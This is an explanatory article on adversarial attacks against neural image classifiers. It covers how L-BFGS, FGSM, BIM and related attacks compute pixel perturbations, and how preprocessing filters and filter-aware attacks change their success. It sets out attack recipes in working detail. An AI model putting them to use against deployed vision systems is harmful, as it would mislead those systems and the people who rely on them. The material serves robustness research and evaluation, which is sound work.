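# L-BFGS, FGSM and BIM attacks on image classifiers, and how input filtering changes their effect

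## Adversarial images, gradients and filters: the basic ideas

An adversarial image is a picture with a small, calculated change added so that an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, gets it wrong. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Three of the earliest methods for computing such changes against neural networks are the box-constrained L-BFGS attack of 2013, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of 2014 and the basic iterative method (BIM) of 2016. All three use the network's derivatives to work out which pixels to alter and in which direction.

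An altered image often passes through a filter, such as a blur, a resize or JPEG compression, before it reaches the network. A common claim is that filters easily neutralise attacks that rely on sharp gradient structure, but not attacks that adapt. Whether this is right depends on what "sharp" and "adapt" mean, and on whether the attacker took the filter into account.

### From pixels to a loss

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so 150,528 in all. In the usual 8-bit format, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Many papers divide by 255 and work on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reader who assumes the wrong scale can easily misread their results.

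A classifier is a function f that takes this list, x, and returns one score for each class. In the usual form, set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network computes raw scores, called logits, and a last operation, the softmax, turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People treat these numbers as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score. If a picture scores 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the label is "cat" and the margin, the gap between the two highest scores, is 0.3.

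The loss J is a better guide for an attacker than the predicted label, because it varies continuously while the label stays the same until it flips. J measures how badly the network does on an image whose true class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

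The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change. In training, those quantities are the network's weights, which training updates by passing the error backward through the network (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017, *Feature Squeezing*). An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓJ. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same backward pass, called backpropagation, to compute these slopes efficiently. Because the weights stay fixed during an attack, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) omits them from the notation and writes the loss as J(X, y).

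If an image of four grey pixels on the 0 to 255 scale has the loss gradient (0.02, −0.01, 0.005, −0.03), brightening the first pixel by one unit raises the loss by about 0.02. Brightening the fourth lowers it by about 0.03, so an attacker would darken that pixel. For a small perturbation r, the total change in loss is roughly r·∇ₓJ, which is each pixel's change multiplied by its slope, summed over all pixels. This is an approximation because the slopes are calculated at x and may be quite different a short distance away. FGSM computes the slopes once, while BIM recomputes them after every small step.

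### The size of a perturbation

Suppose the attacker changes the four pixels by r = (3, −4, 0, 0). We can measure the size of this change in several reasonable ways.

- The L1 size adds up the changes, ignoring their signs: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 size is ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The L∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel: 4.

L1 and L2 are both cases of one formula, ‖r‖ₚ = (Σ|rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p equal to 1 or 2, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. The choice of measure can change which of two changes counts as larger. If the attacker spreads the change out instead, as (2, −2, 2, −2), its L1, L2 and L∞ sizes are 8, 4 and 2, which is larger than before by L1 but smaller by the other two. With the gradient above, the spread-out version also raises the loss slightly more, by about 0.13 compared with 0.10.

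The budget, ε, is a limit on the L∞ size of the change to an image. Any number of pixel values may change, each by up to ε. A budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale is about 0.063 on the 0 to 1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this kind of limit by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a good classifier should give the same output when every pixel changes by less than that. Carlini and Wagner argue that no such distance matches human judgement of similarity perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

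L-BFGS is a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that causes a misclassification. FGSM and BIM are fixed-budget attacks, which try to raise the loss as much as possible while keeping the perturbation's size within a limit ε. To compare the attacks on a common scale, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, divide the L2 norm of the perturbation by the L2 norm of the image.

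### The attacker's aim and knowledge

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss J for the true class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular label the attacker chose beforehand, so the attacker lowers J for that label. Kurakin and colleagues point out that on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Some targets are much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

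Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit images and see the system's answers, which may include the scores or only the final label. Gray-box attacks fall in between. L-BFGS, FGSM and BIM all need gradients, so in their basic form they are white-box attacks on the network.

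An attacker without the weights can instead compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it works on the intended one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the standard terms, in which the model that supplies the gradients is the surrogate, the model under attack is the target, and a perturbation that succeeds on both is said to transfer. Kurakin and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by printing adversarial images made with one model and using them to fool a phone app that ran another.

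Transfer is also a useful way to think about filters. A blur followed by a network computes a different function of the pixels than the network alone. If someone computes a perturbation on the network alone and then sends the image through the blur, they are relying on transfer, even though the network's weights are the same.

### What the common filters do

A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels around it. A Gaussian blur also averages, but gives nearer neighbours more weight, following a bell curve. A median filter slides a window over the image and, as *Shield* (2018) describes it, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. A single outlying pixel affects the median much less than the mean. For example, in a neighbourhood with the values 100, 101, 102, 103 and 180, the mean is 117.2 and the median is 102.

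Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. Eight bits allow 256 levels per colour, and Guo and colleagues cut this to three bits, which allow eight. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, generally rounding the finest patterns most roughly. Decompression rebuilds the pixels from the rounded amounts. A quality setting, which runs up to 100, controls how rough the rounding is.

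Some researchers put these filters in front of a classifier to defend it, but many systems contain similar steps for other reasons. Most classifiers accept only one image size, so photographs of other sizes have to be adjusted to fit. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that ResNet-family classifiers almost always resize the picture to 256×256 and then crop it to the central 224×224. JPEG is widely used because it saves space, and *Feature Distillation* (2018) treats it as a nearly compulsory component of image sensors. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *FAdeML*, also count noise filters as common components and criticise earlier attack research for leaving them out.

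Leaving out a classifier's normal preprocessing can make attacks look more effective than they are. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that many experimenters had fed adversarial images straight into the victim model without its usual resizing and cropping, and that attacks did worse once those steps were restored.

### Filter-unaware and filter-aware attacks

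With a filter H in front of the classifier f, the whole system computes f(H(x)). A filter-unaware attack uses the gradient of the loss for f(x), as if H were not there. A filter-aware attack uses the gradient of the loss for f(H(x)), which is calculated back through the network and then through the filter. Khalid and colleagues use the term "filter-aware" for their own attack. They also distinguish the case where the attacker can alter the image after filtering, in which the filter offers no protection regardless of what the attacker knows.

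An attacker who knows how a system resizes images can fool it with a much smaller perturbation. One crude resizing method keeps a single pixel from each block and discards the rest, so an attacker who doesn't know this puts most of the perturbation on pixels that never reach the classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect with an untargeted black-box attack on images that the system shrank from 1,024 pixels across to 224. With pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale, the unaware attack needed an average L2 change of 16.5. An aware version needed 3.7, almost the same as the 3.6 needed without resizing.

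The terms "white-box" and "gray-box" don't reliably show whether the attacker in a paper's tests knew about the filter. Guo and colleagues give their attacker every weight of the network but no knowledge of the filter, and call this gray-box. Others might well call it white-box because the attacker knows the whole network. NIST uses "white-box" for attackers who also know about the defence, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats that knowledge as a standard assumption when testing a defence. By that standard, a filter tested only against attackers who don't know about it hasn't yet been properly tested as a defence.

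### Counting successes

Kurakin and colleagues call every image that an attack produces "adversarial", even when the attack fails and the classifier labels the image correctly. Readers therefore need to know which images were counted to interpret a percentage.

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The attack success rate, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define it, covers only images that the classifier had right to begin with, and gives the share of those that it now gets wrong. The two fit together:

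accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

If a classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly and an attack has an 80% success rate on those images, the classifier still labels 18% of all images correctly under attack. Guo and colleagues instead count any change of prediction as a success, including a change from one wrong label to another, and divide by the total number of images, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

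The destruction rate, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, measures what a filter or other transformation undoes. Let C(x, y) be 1 if the classifier labels x as y and 0 if it does not. For the k-th image, with true class yₖ and perturbation rₖ, define

sₖ = C(xₖ, yₖ) · [1 − C(xₖ + rₖ, yₖ)]

This equals 1 only if the classifier was right on the clean image and wrong on the attacked one. The destruction rate is then

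d = Σₖ sₖ · C(H(xₖ + rₖ), yₖ) / Σₖ sₖ

Of the attacked images that fooled the classifier, d is the share that it gets right again after filtering. All other images are left out of the calculation, so the accuracy of the filtered system can't be worked out from d alone. The counts below are invented. Each row starts from 1,000 images and assumes, for simplicity, that the filter changes the classifier's answers only on images where the attack succeeded.

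| Case | Right when clean | Attack fools | Filter restores | Destruction rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good classifier, strong attack | 900 | 850 | 680 | 80% | 73% |
| Poor classifier, strong attack | 300 | 250 | 200 | 80% | 25% |
| Good classifier, weak attack | 900 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 82% |

The first two rows have the same high destruction rate but very different final accuracies. The third has the lowest destruction rate and the best final accuracy, because the attack fooled few images. Real filters also break the simplifying assumption. A heavy blur can make the classifier fail on images it still classified correctly after the attack, and these errors lower the final accuracy without changing d.

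## The L-BFGS attack: the smallest change that works

The L-BFGS attack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give it a label chosen by the attacker. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* to test the common assumption that a tiny change to a correctly classified image does not change its label. The attack is named after the general-purpose optimisation method it uses for the search, limited-memory BFGS (after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno).

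### The problem and its penalty form

Let x be an image with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and let l be the label the attacker wants. Writing f for the label that the classifier gives, rather than its scores, the problem is

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The second condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel between black and white. If the classifier already gives x the label l, the smallest change is r = 0.

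The label has no useful slope for an optimiser to follow, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the first condition with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is small when the network gives l a high probability, and c sets the penalty per unit of perturbation. The attack solves this problem for a series of values of c to find the one that gives the smallest successful r. Later papers, including Carlini and Wagner's, use a squared L2 norm in the penalty, c‖r‖₂². Squaring doesn't change which of two perturbations is smaller, but it changes the balance between the penalty and the loss, so the same value of c has a different effect in each version.

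An invented example shows what c does. Suppose the image can change in only one direction, and the target's logit minus the original class's logit is 2r − 4. The label flips at r = 2. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the minimum is at the r for which c = 2(1 − p), where p is the target's probability.

| c | Best r | Target's probability | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.10 | 0.90 | yes |
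| 0.6 | 2.42 | 0.70 | yes |
| 0.98 | 2.02 | 0.51 | yes |
| 1.2 | 1.80 | 0.40 | no |

In the L-BFGS objective, c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so the largest c that still works gives the smallest successful perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues write that they searched for the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead.

### How L-BFGS searches

Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, repeatedly steps against the gradient. The gradient gives a direction but not a good step length, which depends on the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to set the step length. For example, the function (r − 3)² has a slope of −6 at r = 0 and −4 at r = 1, so its curvature is 2. From r = 1, Newton's method takes a step of 4/2 = 2, which lands exactly on the minimum at r = 3.

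With many pixels, the curvature is a matrix, the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of pixel values. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, that is about 22.7 billion entries. Quasi-Newton methods avoid computing them by estimating the curvature from the change in gradient between two successive points, as in the example. BFGS stores its estimate as a full matrix, which is still far too large here. L-BFGS stores only the last few steps, often about ten, and the change in gradient over each. One iteration runs as follows.

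1. Compute the gradient g of the whole objective at the current image.
2. Set q = g. For each stored step s and gradient change y, from newest to oldest, compute α = (s·q)/(y·s) and subtract αy from q.
3. Multiply q by a rough overall scale for the inverse curvature, usually (s·y)/(y·y) from the newest pair, and call the result z.
4. For each pair from oldest to newest, compute β = (y·z)/(y·s) and add (α − β)s to z.
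5. Move the image along −z, shortening the step if the objective doesn't fall enough. Store the new s and y and drop the oldest pair.

In the example, s = 1, y = 2 and g = −4. The recipe gives z = −2, so the step is 2, as before. For a real image, storing ten pairs takes about 3 million numbers instead of 22.7 billion.

The box-constrained version, L-BFGS-B, first identifies which pixels should stay at a limit. If a pixel is fully white and only making it brighter would lower the objective, the method holds it at 1. It then applies the quasi-Newton step to the remaining pixels.

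If the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl, the penalty method would give the exact answer. A neural network's loss generally isn't convex, so the search can settle in a dip that isn't the lowest, and Szegedy and colleagues describe their result as an approximation. Any successful perturbation sets an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, but a failed search doesn't rule out a smaller one.

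The L-BFGS attack takes much more computation than FGSM, which needs only one gradient. L-BFGS computes at least one gradient per iteration and repeats the search for each value of c. Szegedy and colleagues don't report a count, but ten values of c with 100 iterations each would take at least 1,000 gradients per image. For comparison, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, limits each attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

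### The original results

Szegedy and colleagues used the attack to make AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, label images of a truck, a dog and other things "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. For their other experiments, they define distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the 0 to 1 scale, √(Σrᵢ²/n), where n is the number of pixel values. If the same definition applies here, the average distortion is about 1.7 levels out of 255.

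They ran more systematic tests on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The table gives the average minimum distortion that reduced each network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights.

| Network | Test error on clean digits | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
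| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Multiplying by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, turns these into ordinary L2 sizes of about 1.6 to 3.9. The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay needed the largest change to fool it, but it misclassified a fifth of the clean test digits. Random noise did far less damage than the attack. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hard for a person to read, about half still got the right label.

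They then tested each network on the images computed against the others. Perturbations computed on the linear classifier with medium weight decay averaged 0.10 and caused 35.9% errors on the network with 100-unit layers. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, since Gaussian noise of the same size caused no errors and noise of 0.3 caused only 5%.

Some of the other transfer figures are less impressive than they look. Images computed on the 100-unit network caused 21.1% errors on the linear classifier with very strong weight decay, but that classifier already misclassified 21.2% of the clean training images. Between the two networks with hidden layers, the transfer error rate was 6.6% from the smaller to the larger and 20.3% in the other direction.

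### Almost no margin in reserve

A true minimum-norm perturbation leaves the target label with no margin. If the target led by any amount, a slightly weaker version of the same perturbation would still give the target label, because the scores vary continuously with the pixels, and the original wouldn't have been the smallest. In practice the search stops a little beyond the boundary, as in the third row of the invented example, where the target leads 0.51 to 0.49.

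Szegedy and colleagues' data show how much a small increase in a perturbation's size matters. They trained two networks, A and B, on one half of MNIST and a third network, C, on the other half. They computed minimum perturbations for the test digits, then enlarged each one to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction.

| Computed on | Tested on | Errors at minimum size (about 0.06) | Errors when enlarged to 0.1 |
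|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |

Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused error rates below 3% on all three networks. The minimum perturbations therefore pointed in a direction that also harmed the other networks, but most were too small to cross those networks' decision boundaries.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever find. The table indicates that, at least for these small networks, the pockets extended well beyond the point where the attack stopped. The enlarged perturbations still caused 100% errors on the network that supplied the gradients. If the pockets were tiny, pushing an image that far past the boundary should often have brought it out on the other side.

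Even saving the image can undo a perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary. The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so saving rounds them. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakened their very small perturbations, so when necessary they adjusted single pixels afterwards to restore the attack. With FGSM at a budget of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, rounding rarely made any difference. Blurring and compression usually change pixels more than rounding does, so they are more likely to push the image back over the boundary. How often they succeed depends on how much they change the classifier's scores as well as the pixels.

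### Carlini and Wagner's version

Carlini and Wagner kept the minimum-norm idea and replaced most of the machinery. In the notation used here, their L2 attack is

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c·g(x + r), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₗ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₗ , −κ )

Z stands for the logits, and κ, the confidence setting, is zero or more. With κ = 0, g measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit of any other class. If the target's logit equals or exceeds that value, g is zero and the optimiser has only the size of the perturbation to reduce. Since c now multiplies the misclassification term, the best choice is usually the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

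They chose this objective after comparing seven on MNIST. Three of them, all using softmax probabilities, found an adversarial image for only about half of the randomly chosen targets. Cross-entropy, the loss in the original attack, always succeeded but needed about a quarter more distortion on average than the logit difference. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to using a single c to balance the two terms throughout the search. An objective based on the target's probability is almost flat near the clean image, so the search needs a huge c to get started (about a million on average, in one case), and that c then makes the later steps far too greedy.

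They give the same reason for cross-entropy, but it fits less well there, because the logarithm keeps the slope steep even when the target's probability is tiny. A more likely problem is that cross-entropy never reaches zero. It keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the label has flipped, so the attack adds distortion to gain extra confidence.

They also removed the need for an optimiser that handles box constraints. They wrote each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. To compare objectives, they tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each, 200,000 in total, although Adam usually got close to its final answer within 1,000 steps. Their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

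The results tables have no row for L-BFGS, so the improvement over the original attack has to be inferred. Carlini and Wagner say that DeepFool, an attack from 2015, finds adversarial images closer to the originals than L-BFGS does. On an ImageNet network, their untargeted L2 attack needed an average change of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

The new objective mattered most against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. Its inventors had reported that it cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits roughly 100 times larger, which pushed the softmax output so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient of the loss rounded to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic and L-BFGS failed. This is called gradient masking. The network looked robust because its gradients were useless to the attacker, but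 harmful perturbations still existed. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it their logit-based objective, and their own attacks succeeded on every image they tried.

With the confidence setting κ, the attacker chooses how far the target's logit must lead every other logit before the misclassification term stops falling. In the invented example, where the lead is 2r − 4, raising κ from 0 to 2 moves the solution from r = 2 to r = 3. This makes the perturbation 50% larger and raises the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.88.

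Carlini and Wagner tested how this affects transfer using two networks, each trained on half of MNIST. Transfer from one to the other rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, where almost every image transferred. Against a distilled network, they needed κ = 40. These values don't carry over to other networks, because a lead of 20 is small where logits run into the hundreds. But the results show that much of the poor transfer of optimisation-based attacks comes from stopping at the boundary, and an attacker can choose to go further.

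### Minimum-norm attacks in current evaluations

Stopping at the boundary is a weakness for an attacker who expects a filter, but it helps researchers measure robustness because the size of the perturbation estimates the distance from the image to the boundary. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 for four correctly classified images. At a limit of 0.3 the estimated accuracy under attack is 75%, and at a limit of 1.0 it is 25%. One run gives this estimate at every limit, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives it only at the limit chosen beforehand. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that success rates at a single limit can mislead, since an attack that does well at one limit may do badly at another.

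*AttackBench* covers 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, but not the original L-BFGS attack. It does include the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose results depend heavily on the implementation. An attack gets an optimality score of 100% if it matches the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. Against one robust classifier of small colour photographs, five libraries' versions of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack scored between 68.8% and 95.5%. The benchmark also limited them to 2,000 passes, including the search for c, which is far fewer than most use by default. Several newer minimum-norm attacks did better overall, and DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) ranked first for L2.

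Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine seven newer minimum-norm methods and keep the smallest perturbation any of them finds for each image. They compare this combination with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that measures accuracy at one perturbation limit. On 13 defended models not used to design it, the combination traced the full curve of accuracy against perturbation size at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞. It used up to 12,000 passes per image. At AutoAttack's usual L∞ limit, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, though the average gap was just 0.2 percentage points.

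The choice of limit strongly affected how defences ranked. Of the 20 defences tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 17 moved by at least five places as the L2 limit varied. The seven methods all rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues caution that they don't accurately assess defences that obscure gradients or contain steps with no usable derivative. The rounding in JPEG compression is one such step.

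## FGSM and BIM: one large step or many small ones

FGSM changes every pixel value by the full ε in one step, in whichever direction raises the loss. BIM takes many small steps, keeping the total change to each pixel value within ε.

### The best single step

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from the linear approximation, in which a perturbation r changes the loss by r·g, where g = ∇ₓJ(x). They asked which r makes this sum largest when no pixel value may change by more than ε. The L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term, rᵢgᵢ, on its own. The largest possible term is ε|gᵢ|, and the attacker gets it by adding ε where the slope is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative:

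r = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. For the four grey pixels from earlier, with slopes (0.02, −0.01, 0.005, −0.03), ε = 2 gives the spread-out change (2, −2, 2, −2) and a predicted rise of 0.13.

The third pixel moves as far as the fourth, even though its slope is one-sixth as steep, because changing it less would not allow larger changes to the others. Under an L2 limit, a large change to one pixel leaves less for the rest, so the best step follows the gradient, r = ε·g/‖g‖₂. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) calls this the fast gradient method. With the same L2 size as the FGSM change, this step would raise the predicted loss by 0.15, but it would change the fourth pixel by 3.2.

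Goodfellow and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain why adversarial images exist at all. Others had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They argued that linear behaviour is enough if the input has many dimensions. Take a unit that computes w·x from n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. The perturbation ε·sign(w) changes its output by

ε·Σ|wᵢ| = εmn

For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, n is 150,528. If m is 0.01, an attack that changes every pixel value by 1/255 of the range moves the output by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if all the weights have the same magnitude, these changes typically move the output by εm√n, or about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. The formula holds m fixed, but units with more inputs tend to have smaller weights. If m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the effect of the attack grows only as √n, but it is still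 about √n times the effect of random noise.

For logistic regression with two classes, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε. With the classes written as y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))), which rises whenever y(w·x + b) falls. The loss is curved, but its gradient is always a positive number times −y·w, so the signs of the slopes are the same at every point. FGSM lowers y(w·x + b) by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, the most that any perturbation within this limit can. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With more than two classes, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to find the most damaging perturbation, because the gradient mixes several weight vectors in proportions that change from point to point.

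FGSM also did well on models where it is only an approximation. On the full MNIST test set at ε = 0.25, it caused a 99.9% error rate in a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. A maxout network, a deeper model built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%. A perturbation of 0.25 is about 64 levels out of 255, which would be very visible in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by arguing that MNIST pixels represent either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits.

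### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM in their physical-world paper. On the 0 to 255 scale, it runs as follows.

1. Start from the clean image X.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Add α·sign(gradient), with α = 1, so that each pixel value moves by one level.
4. Clip every pixel value to the range from X − ε to X + ε, and to the range from 0 to 255.
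5. Go back to step 2 until the number of steps reaches min(ε + 4, 1.25ε).

The formula gives 5 steps for a budget of 4, 10 for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. Kurakin and colleagues chose it by rule of thumb, to let the image reach the edge of the box without too much computation. At ε = 16, a pixel value ends at the edge only if at least 18 of its 20 steps go in the same direction. Many pixel values don't reach it, so BIM's perturbations are often finer than FGSM's at the same budget.

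On a linear model, BIM produces the same perturbation as FGSM, ε·sign(w), if it takes at least ε/α steps. The gradient is the same everywhere, so every step moves each pixel value in the same direction until clipping stops the change at ε. The two attacks also match on two-class logistic regression, where the gradient's components change in size but not in sign. If BIM takes enough steps and still gives a different result, some component must have changed sign because of curvature, including the kinks between the flat pieces of a piecewise linear network.

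An invented example with two grey pixels shows how much this can matter. Let the budget be 4, and let the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit be

D = −(r₁ − 1.5)² + 0.5r₂ − 1

The classifier is wrong when D is above zero. The loss, ln(1 + e^D), rises with D. At the clean image, the slopes of D with respect to the two pixels are 3 and 0.5. Both are positive, so FGSM adds 4 to each pixel.

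| Attack | Change (r₁, r₂) | D | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | −3.25 | 0.04 | right |
| FGSM | (4, 4) | −5.25 | 0.01 | right |
| BIM, step 1 | (1, 1) | −0.75 | 0.39 | right |
| BIM, step 2 | (2, 2) | −0.25 | 0.58 | right |
| BIM, step 3 | (1, 3) | 0.25 | 0.83 | wrong |
| BIM, step 4 | (2, 4) | 0.75 | 1.14 | wrong |
| BIM, step 5 | (1, 4) | 0.75 | 1.14 | wrong |

FGSM lowers D by 2, although the linear approximation predicts a rise of 14, and the classifier becomes more confident of the right answer. A smaller budget wouldn't help, because FGSM moves both pixels by the same amount and D stays below zero at every such point. The classifier errs only if the first pixel moves a little and the second moves a lot. After two BIM steps, the slope for the first pixel has changed sign, so BIM reverses that pixel's direction. The pixel then alternates between 1 and 2, because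 every step has length 1 however small the slope is.

Real networks are well short of linear by this standard. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The average cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.13. That is far more than chance would give in so many dimensions, but the two attacks were still finding different perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that a linear approximation is good enough to break many networks, but that doesn't mean it describes the whole box well.

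### The least-likely class and the random start

To cause more striking errors than a mix-up between two breeds of sled dog, Kurakin and colleagues added a targeted variant of BIM. It finds the class that the network considers least likely for the clean image, y_LL, and steps toward it:

X ← Clip( X − α·sign(∇J(X, y_LL)) )

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the target class. The step length and number of steps are the same as for BIM. For a well-trained classifier, the least likely class is usually very unlike the true one, so an image of a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. Another version takes a single step of length ε toward y_LL.

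The standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), established by *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), is BIM with a random start. It moves the image to a random point in the ε-box, then takes sign steps, clipping after each. An attacker can run it from several starting points and keep the result with the highest loss. BIM is also called I-FGSM, and some papers call any version of it PGD.

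Mądry and colleagues used the random starts to explore the box. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. For five images from each set, they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no extreme outliers. Yet the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the box. Mądry and colleagues concluded that attacks using only gradients are unlikely to find perturbations with a much higher loss than those PGD finds. They also found harmful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the clean image, although FGSM's approximation implies that such perturbations help the classifier.

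### Damage to an undefended network

Kurakin and colleagues ran the attacks on Inception v3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and budgets (ε) from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at 128, where people couldn't recognise the images either. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM below a budget of about 48, but larger budgets didn't make it more effective. The iterative least-likely-class attack caused the model to misclassify most images at small budgets.

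A second paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), reports error rates of 63% to 69% for FGSM with budgets from 2 to 32, and over 99% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. Its accuracy figures for ordinarily trained Inception v3 networks show that the iterative attack exceeds 99% only with a large budget.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
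|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One-step, least-likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| BIM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The FGSM row comes from a shorter training run with a clean accuracy of 76.8%, compared with about 78.3% for the others, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. The one-step least-likely-class attack used a single gradient and did about as much damage as BIM. In these results, the choice of loss mattered as much as the number of steps, and only combining a distant target with many steps made the network fail almost completely.

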